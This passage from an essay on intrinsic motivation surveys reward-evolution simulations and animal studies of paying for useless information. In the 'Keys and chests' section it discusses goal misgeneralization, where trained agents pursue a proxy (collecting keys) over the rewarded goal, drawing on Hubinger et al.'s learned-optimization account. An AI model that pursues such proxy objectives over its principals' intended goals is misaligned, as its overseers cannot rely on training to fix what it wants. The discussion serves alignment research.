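*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested this idea in simulation. The researchers kept the learning method the same and searched for the reward function that produced the fittest agents, where fitness depended on how often an agent ate during its life. Reward was a signal inside the agent, whereas in most of the earlier experiments with trained networks it was the selection criterion. The agent learned from experience which actions led to the most reward and usually took them, so reward was close to being its final goal.

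In the first simulated world, food was in one corner of a grid and water in another, and the corners changed from one life to the next. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but an agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave a large reward for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. Every function that beat the best one based on eating alone penalised thirst in this way. But some functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough.

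The second world had two boxes. When an agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes contained food throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps. In another, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh, Lewis and colleagues list the best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried for each version in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

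| Situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, a box has just opened | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box has just opened | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

Both reward functions gave a higher reward for opening a box than for not opening one, even when the agent got nothing to eat. In the second version, agents with the best reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, whereas agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn this.

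These agents sought open boxes rather than information, and what they learned was a by-product. The agent in a third world came closer to curiosity. A worm was hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The researchers let the reward function include a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current situation. The bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation.

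| What the agent's reward depended on | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (the agent moved at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating and actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The best reward function weighted the bonus at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. The agent planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so it expected to find worms where it had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck. The bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

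Some of this improvement came from memory. Calculating the bonus requires a record of when the agent last took each action, which the agent rewarded only for eating did not use. The researchers also chose which features a reward function could include, so their searches show that a preference for novelty can be selected if it is available, but not how likely evolution is to produce one.

### Limits and lifespan

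If a desire to explore makes up for an agent's limitations, a more capable agent should need it less. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this in the same corridors with agents that could see the worm from anywhere but plan only a certain number of steps ahead. From some squares, an agent had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating. The bonus didn't help agents that could plan this far, nor those that didn't plan at all, because they moved at random whatever the reward. It did help agents that planned fewer steps ahead, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

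When the worm was hidden again, Sorg and colleagues compared the agent with the bonus to one that tracked which corridors it had checked and planned accordingly. The second agent ate about 55 per cent more worms, although it had no reward for exploring and explored only to find food.

A limited agent may also do better if it dislikes some kinds of uncertainty. In another world, the agent's sensors couldn't distinguish two squares inside a dark room, so its predictions there kept failing. The best reward function gave a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried but heavily penalised failed predictions. Agents with this function avoided the room and ate about six and a half times as many worms as agents rewarded only for eating.

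Lifespan should matter too. Singh and colleagues point out that with enough time in an unchanging world, their box-opening agents could have learned the best behaviour from a reward for eating alone. Rewarding box-opening as well helps because the agents don't live long enough to do so. But the researchers never varied lifespan on its own, so they haven't shown this experimentally. A longer life would not have helped the worm-hunting agent that got stuck, because its problem was a false assumption rather than a lack of experience.

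Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between wanting food and wanting to explore. Both eating and exploring tend to lead to reproductive success without guaranteeing it, though exploring does so less directly.

### Paying for useless information

Many animals seek information they can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaques choose between two coloured targets. Whichever target a monkey chose, it received a large or a small drink of water a few seconds later, with equal probability. One target first produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the other produced a meaningless symbol. One monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time, and the other monkey almost always chose it.

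The monkeys might have used the information to prepare for the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which both targets led to the information well before the water arrived, but one gave it sooner. The monkeys preferred that target, and they switched their preference when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours.

The monkeys gave up nothing for the information, but the starlings in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) gave up most of the food they could have had. Instead of an option that provided food 50 per cent of the time but gave no useful signal, they chose one that provided food 20 per cent of the time and showed at once whether it was coming. The birds had to wait ten seconds in either case, and knowing the result didn't let them change it or leave early.

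The starlings chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time. They still strongly preferred it when it provided food only 10 per cent of the time, which lost them 80 per cent of the food they could have had. At 5 per cent, their choices varied more, and they reliably preferred the other option only when the informative one never provided food. When they could choose between the signals directly, they usually picked the one associated with more food, so they weren't confused about the signals.

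*On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* lists human gamblers, macaques, pigeons and rats among the animals that have chosen a less rewarding option because it was informative. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people will also work to get information they can't use.

### Taste, anticipation or a rule of thumb

One explanation is a general taste for information, or a dislike of being uncertain. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) report in their review *To know or not to know?* that people and monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain. In macaques, the same neurons responded to cues for more water and to the target that signalled upcoming information, so the monkeys' brains may value both in a similar way.

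An animal with a general taste for information should want bad news as well as good, and pigeons don't seem to seek signals that identify only bad outcomes. But rats, and starlings after some training, preferred the informative option even when no signal announced food. These results are weaker evidence for a general taste than they seem, because an animal that knows the signal for "no food" can treat the absence of that signal as good news.

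Animals might instead seek information because they enjoy anticipating a reward. Suppose ten seconds of waiting is worth 4 to an animal if it knows that food is coming, −1 if it knows that none is coming, and 1 if it doesn't know. At even odds, waiting with the information is worth 1.5 on average, so the animal should prefer to know, because good news adds more enjoyment than bad news takes away. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a model of this kind, which reproduces another finding, that macaques preferred a target that always gave information to one that gave it half the time, and preferred that one to a target that never did.

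A simpler version leaves out enjoyment and supposes that a signal becomes attractive by association with food, while the signal for no food has little effect. This would explain why the pigeons in *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) still strongly preferred the informative option when its signal for food appeared in only one trial in eight. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations from a dislike of uncertainty.

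Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that the starlings follow a foraging rule that usually works. A wild predator that learns its prey will escape can abandon the chase and hunt something else, so it never has to wait for food that it knows isn't coming. When it judges its options, it may therefore not count such waiting. In ten trials, the informative option provides two meals, and only the 20 seconds of waiting before those meals count. The other option provides five meals, and all 100 seconds of waiting count because the bird doesn't know whether food is coming. The informative option therefore seems to provide a meal every 10 seconds, and the other option a meal every 20 seconds.

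However, the rule must also leave out the 25 seconds between trials. If the birds had counted that time, the informative option would have been worse even if they could have left as soon as they saw the bad news. With these odds, it would have been better only if they could have found the next opportunity within about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that animals ignore search time when comparing options because it is the same for every option, but this makes the rule less accurate in the wild.

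The researchers tested their account by delaying the information until the end of the ten seconds. The starlings then almost always chose the option with more food. The foraging rule predicts this, but so do the other explanations, since late information doesn't shorten the uncertainty or leave time to enjoy good news.

Differences between species are more informative. The rule in its original form predicts that an animal will choose information however much food it loses, but rats stop choosing it when the loss is large. Ajuwon and colleagues report that goldfish showed no preference for information even after learning the task, so learning that signals predict food doesn't inevitably produce the preference.

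More than one explanation may be correct. The foraging account is mainly about why selection favoured the preference, while pleasure and dislike of uncertainty are possible mechanisms behind it. Selection could have made good news enjoyable because animals that sought it wasted less time on hopeless chases.

### Keys and chests

Training can also lead an agent to keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so an agent had good reason to pick up every key it found. In the test mazes, keys outnumbered chests, but the agents still collected keys they could never use and prioritized this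 over opening chests.

Hubinger and colleagues had described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They consider trained systems that themselves search for actions that serve an objective. Such a system may learn the objective that training rewarded, such as opening chests, and collect keys only as a means to it. Or it may learn a proxy instead, such as having keys. While keys are scarce, both objectives lead to the same behaviour and so to the same reward.

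Hubinger and colleagues also argue, much as Samuelson and Swinkels do, that a network might learn a proxy instead of the intended goal because the proxy is easier to use. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects that goal. Pain makes the calculation unnecessary. Likewise, learning to value keys may be easier for a network than keeping track of how many it still needs.

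Similarly, an agent trained on tasks where reading another document always helps might end up wanting to read documents whether or not they help.

### Taking away the usefulness

We can test whether an agent seeks information as a means or as an end by making the information useless and seeing whether the agent still seeks it. For example, once an agent has learned to walk back and read the sign in the corridor, we can put the same prize behind both doors and let the agent see this. We can also move the sign, as before, to check whether the agent is acting out of habit.

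| Why the agent read the sign | Useless sign in its old place | Useless sign in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| As a means to the prize | Stops reading it | Ignores it |
| From habit | Walks back to it | Walks back to the old place |
| For its own sake | Walks back and reads it | Goes to the new place |

Seeking useless information shows that an agent values it for its own sake only if the agent knows it is useless. An agent that wanted only chests would also collect spare keys if it wrongly expected to find more chests. Langosco and colleagues' test mazes don't rule out either this mistake or habit as the explanation. A stronger test would remove every chest and check whether the agent still collected keys after learning from experience that they were useless.

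Animals remain attracted to the opportunity to explore when exploring brings no food. Singh and colleagues report that rats will even cross an electrified grid to explore somewhere new. Some psychologists once thought that animals explored because exploration had led to food in the past. If that were so, exploration would lose its attraction when food stopped following it, as a learned signal for food does.

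The macaques and starlings provide good evidence against habit as the explanation, because they learned their preferences in experiments where the information had never been useful. The macaques also changed their choice when the other colour became the informative one. But they may have wanted good news rather than information in general.

More recent work on language-model agents suggests the opposite. In the office tasks described earlier, agents rarely took a permitted shortcut unless it was useful, so they seem to have treated shortcuts as a means rather than an end. But most of the shortcuts did not involve information.

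### Whether goals explain anything

A sceptic might object that mentioning goals adds nothing to a description of behaviour. Saying that a starling chooses the informative option because it wants information seems to describe the choice twice. We could give the same kind of explanation for an object that wants nothing, such as a doorstop that stays where it is.

Attributing a goal to an agent lets us predict what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it yet. If a monkey chooses the red target because it wants information, it should learn to choose the other target when the colours swap meanings. We couldn't predict this just from knowing that it chooses red, and the prediction could have turned out to be false. Saying that a doorstop wants to stay put adds nothing to what we can already predict from its weight and friction.

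In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the goal is also a separate part of the agent, its reward function. When the researchers replaced it and left the rest of the learner unchanged, the agent learned to do something else. The goal is therefore one of the causes of the agent's behaviour. A trained network may have no separate part that corresponds to a goal, so evidence of one must come mainly from how the network behaves when conditions change.

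The sceptic is right about cases where no test has yet distinguished between two possible goals. Ajuwon and colleagues point out that most animal experiments have offered only information about food or drink. A truly curious animal should also want to know about other things, such as what other animals are doing or the layout of its surroundings.
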